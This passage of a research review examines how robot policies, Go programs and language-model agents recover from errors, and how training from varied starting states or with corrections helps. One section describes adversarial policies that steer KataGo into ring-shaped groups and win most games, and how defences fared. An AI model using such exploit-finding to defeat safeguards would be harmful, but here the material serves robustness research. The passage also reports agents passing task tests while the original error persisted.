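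On LIBERO, this effect is large enough to reverse the ranking of two policies. Of the 200 test states, 42 came from failed runs, and on these Cosmos Policy recovered 70.5 per cent of the time and π0.5 58.1 per cent. But 12 of the 42 came from π0.5's failures and none from Cosmos Policy's. On the other 30, π0.5 recovered 69 per cent of the time and Cosmos Policy 62 per cent, although 30 states are too few to show which policy is better.

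Even with these allowances, a pretrained policy often gets stuck in states from which other policies of the same general kind recover. Lan and colleagues found something similar in simulated robots that had no pretraining. Pretraining on broad data has evidently not removed these weaknesses in individual policies.

The results also don't tie recovery to pretraining in any simple way. UnifoLM and π0.5 both learned from robot data before their developers adapted them to LIBERO, yet their scores differ by 16 points. Li and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from more varied data and from predicting the next subtask before it moves, which may help it estimate how much of the task is still intact. Fast-WAM came second on LIBERO without any pretraining on robot data. π0.5 recovered best on LIBERO but finished last on RoboTwin.

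Recovery also seems to involve more than one skill. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA recovered in 86 per cent of cases when the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in only 22 per cent when this happened while putting one down. Fast-WAM recovered less often than LingBot-VA in the first situation, at 50 per cent, but more often in the second, at 65 per cent.

Robustness to other kinds of change doesn't ensure recovery either. LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark, alters conditions such as the lighting, camera angle and layout before a task begins. Cosmos Policy scores 82.2 per cent on it and Fast-WAM 51.5 per cent, but Fast-WAM recovered from mistakes slightly more often. A person who took over the arm in 50 of the LIBERO scenarios completed 82 per cent of them, so there is still room for the models to improve.

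### What an error leaves behind for a language-model agent

Before each action, a language-model agent reads a *context* containing its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. An error therefore changes both the environment, where a file may now be broken, and the context, which now includes a record of the mistake. That record could help the agent work out what went wrong, or mislead it.

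Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test that separates the two. Letta, a company that builds agents, had GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak model, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. It then had five stronger models continue from the failed attempts. In one setting, the new model inherited only the environment left by the failed attempt. In another, it also received a summary of the earlier actions, and in a third, it received the full list of actions instead of the summary.

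The damaged environment alone lowered the models' scores markedly. Adding the summary of how the damage had come about lowered them further, and the full list of actions gave the worst results.

Overall, the models averaged 26.3 per cent on the original tasks and 11.2 per cent when they continued from failures. The recovery test leaves out the tasks that GPT-4o mini could solve, which were presumably easier, so the choice of tasks probably explains part of the drop. It doesn't affect the comparison between the three settings, since all three use the same failures.

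The models also ranked differently in recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8 per cent, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery, although its 20.2 per cent from a clean start was below average. With five models, one or two changes in rank are weak evidence, but GPT-5's rise from below average to first is hard to explain if recovery is just general ability.

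### Models that make more errors after seeing their own

A controlled experiment suggests why a record of mistakes does harm. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

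Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the model could score well without fixing earlier mistakes.

When the record contained no errors, the largest models were almost always right at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the record rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled a long context better but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

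The suspected cause is pretraining itself. A language model learns to predict how a text will continue, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain more of them. If that is right, pretraining makes a model competent but also makes it tend to keep acting like an agent that makes mistakes.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their developers trained them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over likely ones. It could also be because their reasoning from earlier turns is removed from the context, and their reasoning in the current turn did not refer to earlier answers.

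Simpler remedies gave mixed results. Telling a model to check its earlier totals helped some models at first, but the checking filled up the context and introduced new errors. Deleting old turns from the context reduced self-conditioning. This worked because the latest total in this task contains everything the model needs, which is rarely true of real tasks.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models from the same Qwen3 family and reports that a simple counter, which the model wrote out and increased by one every turn, remained reliable where the running total had failed.

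Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20 per cent of those on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning. These figures are rough because in agent tasks, unlike in adding numbers, it is often a matter of opinion which step was wrong and why.

### How often agents correct themselves

Tests that begin from failures leave out errors that an agent quickly corrected. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 complete runs of desktop and web tasks, both successful and unsuccessful, and found 1,403 errors. The agents resolved 725 of them (52 per cent) without outside help, often within a few steps.

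On desktop tasks, three models resolved between 46 and 66 per cent of their errors. GPT-5 resolved 33 per cent of its errors on web tasks, but the records of those runs contain no screenshots, so annotators may have missed some recoveries. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent got back on course as it continued, without visibly noticing its error.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, report much lower figures. They linked everyday computer tasks into longer ones, so that a mistake in one part would spread to the next, and collected 619 failed runs by six agents. They then restarted each agent from states 0 to 25 steps after its own decisive error, without telling it that anything was wrong. They counted a state as solved if at least one of three attempts completed the whole task.

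GPT 5.5 did best, but it solved at most 25.5 per cent of the states at any of the six restart points. Claude Opus 4.8 solved at most 7.7 per cent. Hu and colleagues had built these long tasks from shorter ones. From a clean start, GPT 5.5 solved 85.0 per cent of the shorter tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 68.9 per cent.

The two studies are compatible because they count different errors. Duan and colleagues count typing into the wrong box as an error and retyping the text in the right one as a recovery, whether or not the agent completes the task. Hu and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest one the agent did not undo in a failed run, which excludes every error the agent corrected in time. Their restarts also use longer tasks than their clean-start test, and each agent is tested on its own failures, the same selection that lowered the scores in RoboRecover.

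Most errors in the failed runs were hard to see. An agent might choose records from the wrong year, for example, and continue for many steps before anything looked odd. The median delay was 17 steps, and 60 per cent of the errors that came to light did so only at the final step. Agents thus seem fairly good at correcting mistakes that have an immediate visible effect, but poor at revisiting decisions that looked fine at the time.

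Agents often fail to recover even when they notice the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 44 per cent of its errors when it restarted five steps after them, yet it completed none of those tasks. Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for the others. Many agents mentioned the problem but left the affected files or orders unchanged.

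General ability also didn't predict how often a model recognised its own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9 per cent of the shorter tasks from a clean start but recognised no more than 18.5 per cent of its errors at any restart point. OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1 per cent of those tasks but recognised between 14.1 and 26.1 per cent of its errors.

### What help changes

Agents may be able to recover but not try to. Bang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by disturbing desktop tasks, then either letting the agent carry on or instructing it to restore a particular earlier state. The instruction raised the rate of successful restoration by about 18 percentage points on average, and they conclude that the ability is "latent rather than absent".

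However, the test doesn't count a repair that continues by a new route, so the low scores without the instruction show only that agents rarely turn back, not that they can't recover.

The instruction helped general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than it helped EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which their developers had trained heavily on computer tasks. Bang and colleagues suggest that such training, whose examples move only towards the goal, may weaken an ability the underlying model had. Consistent with this, EvoCUA-32B almost never restored an earlier state, although it completed 54.88 per cent of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, against 38.76 per cent for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B.

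But the comparison is between different models, not the same model before and after specialised training, so the suggestion remains untested. Trying to restore earlier states during ordinary runs also had only a small effect on whole tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose to 41.56 per cent, and EvoCUA-32B's fell to 51.55 per cent. Each figure averages two runs, and the spread between runs was about as large as the changes.

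*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) varied the amount of help more finely. It used 129 errors that ten open-weight models had made in customer-service tasks, sequences of tool calls and everyday apps. Twelve models resumed from the state just after an error. They received either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan that described the damage and gave a tested way to undo it, if one was known.

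Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent corrects the error, damages nothing else and finishes the task. In the customer-service tasks, the agent must also follow company policy and tell the customer about the mistake. The table gives results in per cent for GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the twelve models, and for all twelve together.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol, error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | All models, error corrected | All models, complete recovery |
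|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice of an error | 21 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Location of the error | 27 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair plan | 43 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

No other model completed more than 3 per cent of recoveries without help. Telling most of them that an error existed, or even which action had caused it, made almost no difference, but giving them a plan did. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that awareness of an error is seldom enough. It also goes further, because these models did not correct the faulty step even though they could read it in their own context.

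Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues checked which of the 129 errors could be fixed. They showed that 57 could be by carrying out a fix, and proved that 15 could not. It is uncertain whether the other 57 can be fixed. GPT-6.1-sol faced 37 of the errors with a known fix and completed 54 per cent of those recoveries with a plan. Half of the twelve models completed fewer than 10 per cent of the recoveries they faced in the same group of tasks.

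These scores would be higher if recovery meant only completing the original task, as it does for the walker. In 40 of the 84 app runs that passed the task's own test, the original error, such as a duplicate payment, was still there. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed the test in 14 to 18 of the 38 customer-service runs whatever help it received, but it corrected no errors without a plan. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the 38 customer-service errors with a plan but never achieved what the customer wanted.

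That last result may have little to do with recovery, because a model that can't finish a task from a clean start won't finish it after a correction either. In 18 of the tool-call tasks, Dokme and colleagues gave the model the exact calls needed for the repair. Compared with giving it a plan, this raised the rate of correction by 14.4 points but the rate of complete recovery by only 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

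### Scoring a model against its own clean run

A fair measure of recovery has to account for how well a model does when nothing goes wrong, so *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares each model with its own fault-free runs. Six models worked through 24 tasks with simulated tools, such as a file system and a travel-booking service. Most runs included one fault partway through, and the model counted as having recovered if it left the environment in the same state as in a separate run without a fault.

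Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two clean runs can end differently. In this experiment, pairs of clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time, which is the baseline for the percentages in the table.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a clean run |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Tool timed out | 91.6 | 59.6 |
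| Parameter had a new name | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Tool was missing | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Tool returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. A timeout lowered it by about 4 points, which is within normal variation. Without the second clean run for comparison, the timeout would have appeared to make 40 per cent of tasks fail.

The wrong values are more worrying than their recovery score suggests. Agents did not treat them as a problem in 41 per cent of cases, compared with about 9 per cent for faults that produced an error message. Often the agent only read the value without using it to change anything, so the environment ended in the right state but the user received wrong information.

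Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that they recovered from faults at about the same rate. The reasoning models changed their next action more often after a fault, by 10.4 points, but treated the result as a problem less often, by 9.3 points. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task, but that task required only correct arithmetic in the current turn, whereas in Kraishan's test the agent had to doubt a result that looked normal.

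Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss from a missing tool in earlier work, *Hell or High Water*. They gave agents a library of 4,450 functions, disabled the first suitable one that an agent tried, and made sure that another route to the answer existed. All the models did worse with a function disabled. Larger models gave more correct answers overall but were only slightly more resilient. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and disabling a function changes how the environment responds as well as the state the agent is in. Still, the result shows that a model can know how to use each function and yet fail to find a second plan.

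### How much credit pretraining deserves

Pretrained agents correct many of their mistakes, and a brief timeout reduces their performance only slightly, so they are not confined to one memorised path. But retrying after a timeout or retyping a date is also an ordinary step in many other tasks. An agent with broad experience would learn such steps even if nobody had trained it to recover, and if the memorisation explanation is right, we would expect more varied training to produce this kind of transfer.

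In the harder cases, an agent has to question a step it has already finished, undo it, and redo the work that depended on it. Text and demonstrations that go directly from a request to a result contain few examples of this, which would explain why agents can describe an error without fixing it. This explanation fits the robot results less well, because picking up a dropped object takes much the same movements as picking it up the first time, yet policies with excellent scores under usual conditions still often fail at it.

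GPT-6.1-sol's lead over the other models in SecondChance could mean that recovery improves as models become more capable. In customer-service tasks, it told the customer about the error in 74 per cent of runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6 per cent. But outsiders don't know how much practice at correcting mistakes its later training included, so they can't attribute the lead to pretraining alone. There is more direct evidence that pretraining alone had not fully developed the ability to recover in one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, because fine-tuning on recorded recoveries made it notice and repair more of its errors.

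## Does training from more starting states close the gap?

All three explanations predict that a policy will recover better if some of its training episodes begin in unfamiliar states, but they differ on how widely this should help. If policies only lack practice, they should improve most near the new starts. If policies memorise trajectories, a few new starts should just give them more trajectories to memorise, and only a wide variety of starts should help in states where no episode began. If the training task left recovery out, new starts should help even very simple policies, as they did with Rajeswaran and colleagues' walkers.

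### Starting near the goal and moving outwards

The simplest way to train from more starting states is to spread them evenly over all the states that matter. Florensa, Held and colleagues tried this in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using a simulated robot arm that had to slide a tight-fitting ring to the bottom of a peg, or put a key into a lock and turn it. The arm earned a reward only for completing the task. Its episodes began anywhere within 40 centimetres of the goal, yet the trained policies succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time in the ring task and 2 per cent in the key task. They had learned to complete the tasks only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was very close to its final position.

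Most of the other episodes were useless as practice, because an untrained arm that starts 30 centimetres from the peg will almost never get the ring onto it by chance, so it gets no reward to learn from.

*Reverse curriculum generation* begins at the end of the task instead. The trainer supplies one state in which the task is complete, and this serves as the first start. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

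1. Take random actions from the current starts, 50 at a time, until this has produced 10,000 states, and pick 200 of them as new starts.
2. Add 100 starts from earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget how to succeed from them.
3. Train the policy on episodes that begin in these states, and estimate how often it succeeds from each.
4. Keep the starts from which it succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and go back to the first step.

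Starts from which the policy succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time need no more training, and those below 10 per cent are still too hard. As the policy improves, the starts between these limits lie further from the goal. The algorithm finds new starts by taking actions, so they are all physically possible, whereas random changes to the joint angles would often put the arm inside another object.

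With the same learning algorithm and the same test, the arm now learned both tasks from a wide range of distant positions. Without the filter in the last step, the arm learned more slowly but still did better than with evenly spread starts.

Evenly spread starts had another weakness in a simple maze, where some policies learned to reach the goal from one side only. Florensa and colleagues traced this to the beginning of training, when the few runs that reached the goal had often all come from the same side. The update then made the policy move in the direction those runs had taken, wherever it was in the maze. Starts that cover the whole maze can therefore still produce a policy that works from only one side if few of them lead to success early in training.

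These results support the practice explanation, but an episode counts as practice only if the policy sometimes succeeds in it. They don't show how well the arm would recover from being knocked mid-movement, because every start had zero velocity. The test positions were also generated much like the training starts, by taking random actions from the goal.

The method assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to every start and back again, which is reasonable for a ring and a peg but more doubtful for a walker. Random actions easily make a standing walker fall, but they almost never return a falling walker to standing. The filter would keep small stumbles and discard falls, so the starts might never spread from stumbles the walker can recover from to postures on the ground.

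### Starting from other agents' states

Lan and colleagues wanted agents that could take over from unfamiliar agents, so they trained new agents from states that other agents had reached. They first trained between 1 and 16 "donor" agents with the SAC algorithm and stored states from their better runs. A new SAC agent then began about 90 per cent of its episodes in one of these states. If it lasted 100 steps, the episode counted as a pass and a new one began. Every new agent trained for three million steps, however many donors it had.

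The table gives the failure rates, in per cent, when these agents took over from SAC strangers that had not served as donors.

| Donors | Humanoid | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 38.0 | 26.9 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 55.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

Humanoid agents trained with a single donor failed more often than those trained with none. Lan and colleagues suspect that the agents overfitted to that donor's runs. We would expect this if the memorisation explanation is right, because an agent can learn a fixed set of responses to one donor's posture as easily as to its own. Starting 90 per cent of their episodes in that posture may also have given the agents less varied experience than ordinary agents get from their own exploration.

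The rise in Humanoid's failure rate from 38.0 to 55.7 per cent is not very strong evidence by itself, because ordinary SAC agents vary so much on that robot and a single donor lowered the failure rate on Hopper. The drop in failure rate from one donor to eight is stronger evidence, because it occurs on all three robots. An agent with one donor began as many episodes in unfamiliar states as an agent with eight, but failed almost five times as often on Humanoid, so the variety of the starts must account for the difference.

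The strangers in the test were not among the eight donors, and Lan and colleagues' earlier map showed that different agents' states hardly overlap. If the same is true of the donors' states, the agents coped with postures in which no training episode had begun, so practice on the wider range of states from eight donors would not fully explain their success. Networks that seemed to have memorised their own path could evidently learn something more general once they had seen enough different postures.

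Donors trained with SAC also prepared Humanoid agents well for strangers trained with TD3, but less well for strangers trained with PPO. With eight donors, the failure rate fell from 33.6 to 7.3 per cent after taking over from TD3 agents, from 48.8 to 24.8 per cent after taking over from PPO agents, and from 83.8 to 59.9 per cent after taking over from PPO agents trained to withstand disturbed observations. Eight more donors made almost no difference, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the huge number of ways a humanoid can run.

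### Restarting from the agent's own past

Training 16 donors to improve one agent is expensive. An agent also passes through many postures of its own as it learns, and Lan and colleagues' *Self-Trajectory Augmentation* uses these instead:

1. Begin each episode either from the usual start or, with a fixed probability, from a stored state. Episodes from stored states are short.
2. Score every state the agent visits by the sum of its next 50 rewards, and store the states whose scores are among the best of the latest round of training.
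3. When the next episode is due to begin from a stored state, pick five at random whose scores are still good by current standards. Restart from the one to which the agent's value network gives the lowest estimate.
4. Train the agent on all its experience as usual.

The score is meant to exclude hopeless states, and the low estimate is meant to pick out unfamiliar ones. The table compares the failure rates (%) of ordinary SAC agents and SAC agents trained this way.

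| Robot | Usual start, ordinary | Usual start, augmented | SAC strangers' states, ordinary | SAC strangers' states, augmented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid | 0.62 | 0.45 | 38.0 | 5.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.16 | 0.00 | 26.9 | 7.3 |
| Hopper | 5.75 | 0.42 | 32.6 | 9.8 |

The augmented agents also earned slightly more reward from the usual start on all three robots. On Humanoid, they did better than agents with 16 donors despite using only three million steps in total, compared with 48 million for the donors alone.

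Much of the gain came from how the restart state was chosen. When the agent restarted from a stored state picked at random, it failed 19.7 per cent of the time on Humanoid. Choosing the state with the lower value estimate from two candidates reduced this to 8.5 per cent, and choosing the lowest of five reduced it to 5.8 per cent. On Hopper the number of candidates made little difference, because the value network gives familiar and unfamiliar states almost the same estimate. Donors worked better there, perhaps because a one-legged robot has few ways to hop and 16 donors show most of them.

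We learn more about practice from this result than from the donor experiment. Keeping all of an agent's early experience had barely helped on Humanoid, but putting the agent back into those early states helped a great deal. The agent needed to try its current behaviour in those states and find out what happened.

The augmented agents still run in a single posture. When they take over from an unfamiliar agent, they shift the body into that posture and keep running, so they have learned to return to their usual path from more states. They have not learned to get up from a fall, because a state is stored as a starting state only if 50 well-rewarded steps follow it, so no episode begins on the ground.

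### Wider starts without a simulator that can be reset

The methods so far require a trainer who can put the world into any chosen state. A *policy cover* achieves something similar when every episode has to begin at the usual start. The idea, from Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, is to keep all the earlier versions of the policy. To produce a new start, the trainer picks one of these versions at random, runs it from the usual start and stops it at a random moment. The policy in training then takes over. After n rounds, the restart distribution is the average of the old policies' visitation distributions:

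$$\mu_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} d^{\pi_i}_{\rho}.$$

The new policy earns a bonus for actions that the cover has rarely tried, which leads it to new states. The policy then joins the cover, and the states it visits become possible starts for the next round. The paper proves that the amount of experience needed grows only polynomially for problems with a limited number of states and for some larger problems with a simple structure.

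One experiment used two chains of states, each working like a combination lock. At every link, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. Each correct action carries a small penalty, and the reward is 5 at the end of one chain and 2 at the end of the other. With chains of 15 links, the standard algorithm PPO never solved the problem in 20 runs. PPO with a bonus for novelty solved it in 55 per cent of runs, and PC-PG solved it in all of them. The agent with the novelty bonus often reached the end of one chain and then stopped exploring the other.

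A cover could also help with recovery because it keeps earlier policies. A walker's early versions fall often, so a trainer who kept them could produce falls to train from long after the current version had stopped falling. This is only an inference from how the method works. The dead ends in the lock are permanent, so that experiment tests exploration, not recovery, and the guarantee applies only to the total reward from the usual start.

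Some real robots have to learn without resets. In *reset-free* training, each attempt begins where the last one ended, so a dropped object stays on the floor until the robot picks it up. The robot therefore starts some attempts from its own failures, without anyone having to set them up. But as the first explanation describes, the robot gets less practice at recovering as it improves, and one irreversible mistake can stop training until a person steps in. A common response is to train a second policy to undo what the first one did.

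Recovery can also appear without any special starts. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent one picture of the finished task, such as a peg in its hole, and no reward. The agent learns which future states tend to follow each action and uses this to estimate which action makes a given state more likely. In every training episode, it tries to reach that one hard goal. A random policy never succeeded at any of the three robot-arm tasks in 600,000 episodes, but the agent first put the peg in its hole after about 16,000 attempts.

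Late in training, the agent could bend down and grasp the peg again after dropping it. Liu and colleagues then moved the object by up to 5 centimetres in each direction, either at the start of an episode or partway through. The policies coped well with changes at the start and moderately well with changes partway through. In three of four comparisons, they did better than policies trained on goals of graded difficulty. The researchers suggest that wide exploration had taken the agents through many unusual states.

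Here recovery improved late in training, whereas a simple version of the practice explanation predicts that it will stagnate as a policy approaches perfection. Perhaps the agent still dropped the peg often enough to keep learning, since a drop did not end the episode. Nobody yet knows why the method explores so well, and it has clear limits. When Liu and colleagues set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent got stuck on the way and left a fair part of the maze unexplored.

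### Robots that learn to get up

At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a robot fell in 26 of the 46 trials, and in 25 of those a person had to help it. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore trained policies whose only task was to get a fallen humanoid robot up. To collect fallen poses, they set a simulated robot's joints at random, dropped it from half a metre, and waited ten seconds for it to settle. This gave them 20,000 poses with the robot on its back and 20,000 with it on its front. They trained on half of each set and kept the rest for testing.

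In the first stage, however, the robot learned to get up from only one standard pose, with few limits on how violently it moved. The reward gave partial credit for raising the body and for putting more weight on the feet. The robot found a way to stand up in less than a second, which would be unsafe on real hardware. In the second stage, a new policy learned to follow that motion at one-eighth of the speed, from the thousands of random poses and on varied terrain.

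The resulting policies worked on a real Unitree G1, a medium-sized humanoid, on six kinds of ground, including grass slopes and snow. The manufacturer's controller could get the robot up only from its back and only on flat ground. He and colleagues call splitting the training into two stages crucial. As with the ring and the key, a wide range of starts helped only after the policy had found some way to succeed.

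Later systems let robots recover from more kinds of falls. *HiFAR* (2025) also trains in stages, begins some episodes in chosen key states, and handles falls to the side as well as the front and back. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) uses no reference motion or standard poses. Its reward includes quantities from balance theory, such as the capture point, which is where the robot would have to step to come to a stop.

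Starting states that cover every posture can still leave out the surroundings that make a fall hard to recover from. *ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses falls under a table, where a policy trained on open floor would try to stand, which can wedge the robot in more tightly. *ROOF* trains a single policy that has no camera and senses only the robot's own body, and rewards it for each reduction in the overlap between the robot and the obstacle. On a real G1 robot, the policy moved clear of a table edge before standing, and in another test it tipped an equipment case aside.

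This work shows that policies can be trained to get up. It can't show how much the additional starting states helped, because every one of these systems also changed the reward. Most of the policies also specialise in getting up. He and colleagues used one policy for rolling over and another for standing, because the two need different movements. Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiments with small simulated robots remain more direct evidence on whether one network can learn to walk and get up without becoming worse at either.

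### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The hardest case for the remedy comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. The attacking program beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although amateur players beat the attacker easily. Such rings are rare when KataGo plays itself.

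KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions with such an attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. After this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. On the discussion thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one contributor expected the fix to take several generations of networks, because learning had to "propagate backward" from the capture to the moves that led to it. Florensa and colleagues' starting states similarly spread outwards from the goal.

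Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the repaired program. They also tested two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds, with 18 per cent of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often attackers won. A program that examines more positions before each move is usually stronger.

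| Program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
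| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

Extra training positions did help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 network lost only 27 per cent of games to the retrained attacker when the network examined 65,536 positions per move. In the nine-round experiment, the defender usually learned to beat each attacker in more than 95 per cent of games. But a new attacker could still win often, in one case after training with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside it. The gift attack exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture.

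A human who has understood the danger of one ring can handle the others, but Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks' knowledge does not carry over smoothly between variants. The memorisation explanation predicts this pattern, which held even when nearly a fifth of the games gave practice against an attacker. The transformer also failed, which suggests that the convolutional design was not the cause and leaves self-play as a likely one.

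This is compatible with the relay experiments, where eight donors were enough to prepare an agent for most strangers, because the two tests measure different things. Lan and colleagues averaged over whatever states the strangers happened to produce, and the strangers did not look for weak spots. An attacker in Go searches for a state that the program handles badly and then steers every game towards it. Training from more starting states can therefore make failures rare while they are still easy for an attacker to find. An agent that fails from 5 per cent of states looks good in a relay test, but an opponent that could choose the states would beat it every time.

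Adding training positions seems to fix a weakness more reliably when nobody is deliberately exploiting it. Past Go programs misplayed a complicated opening called the flying dagger, and KataGo's developers fixed this by adding hand-made positions to its training. The transformer trained without those positions, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the weakness seems to have reappeared in a game the transformer played against a professional.

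The programs in the table are no longer current. KataGo's public training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and its update notes do not mention the ring weakness. The new networks are stronger in ordinary play, but the earlier transformer gives no reason to expect that the switch removed the weakness.

### What wider starts cost

A trainer needs a way to put the policy into the new states. In Go this is easy, because a program can set up any position exactly. Reverse curricula and Self-Trajectory Augmentation need a simulator that can restore a state in full, including speeds and contacts. On a real robot or a live website, someone has to recreate the state by acting. A policy cover does this automatically but uses extra experience. With a discount factor of 0.99, an old policy runs for about 100 steps on average before each handover.

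Training from hopeless starts wastes effort, but a filter that removes them can also remove the states that matter most. Florensa and colleagues drop any start from which the current policy succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time, and rely on it being added back later as the easier starts spread. Lan and colleagues' scoring rule excludes falls. Dropping a robot from half a metre avoids both problems, but some of the resulting poses may never occur in a real fall. The robot might still learn something general from practising in such poses, although the theory of restarts includes worst cases in which unreachable starts make the rewards uninformative.

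Finding the right starts can take more computation than training on them. In the nine-round Go experiment, the search for attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think finding varied attacks with less computation is one of the main ways to make a program robust.

Training from unusual starts also leaves less time for the main task. Humanoid agents with 16 donors, which began only a tenth of their episodes in the usual way, failed 2.65 per cent of the time from the usual start, compared with 0.62 per cent for ordinary agents. KataGo's developers kept the share of special positions tiny to protect its normal play, while Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength in exchange for more practice against attacks. Self-Trajectory Augmentation avoided this trade-off on all three robots, but it added only states in which the agent was already running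 well.

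## Do examples of recovery teach more than further examples of success?

Starting from a wider range of states helps a policy that learns by trial and error, but a policy that copies demonstrations needs someone to show it how to recover. These corrections take more work to record than ordinary successes because the trainer first has to produce a mistake, so they are worth recording only if they teach more than the same amount of extra success data. Under the third explanation, they should. But a policy may benefit from any additional training on its task, so if a study only adds corrections to a dataset, any improvement could come from the corrections specifically or just from the extra training.

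### Three ways to obtain corrections

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van from camera images by copying a human driver. To supply the corrections missing from the driver's demonstrations, he shifted each image to show the road as it would look if the van had drifted to one side, and computed the steering that would bring it back. This requires no extra driving, but the trainer must know enough geometry to work out both the new view and the right correction.

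DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", gets its corrections from the expert. Ross and colleagues published it in 2011:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy to copy the recordings.
2. Run this policy and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

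The algorithm comes with a guarantee. Let ε_N be the error rate of the single policy that best fits the expert's answers from all N rounds. If N grows roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{E})+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where T is again the length of the task and u the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert then takes over.

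In each round of the proof, the learner commits to a policy before it sees the states on which that policy will be evaluated. A learner that refits to all past data makes, on average over the rounds, almost as few errors as the best fixed policy would have made. Since each policy is evaluated on the states it reached itself, at least one must make few errors there. The guarantee is of little use if no available policy can copy the expert in all those states, or if the expert can't recover either. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), trainers of complex policies often use gradient descent on each new batch of data instead of refitting to all of it.

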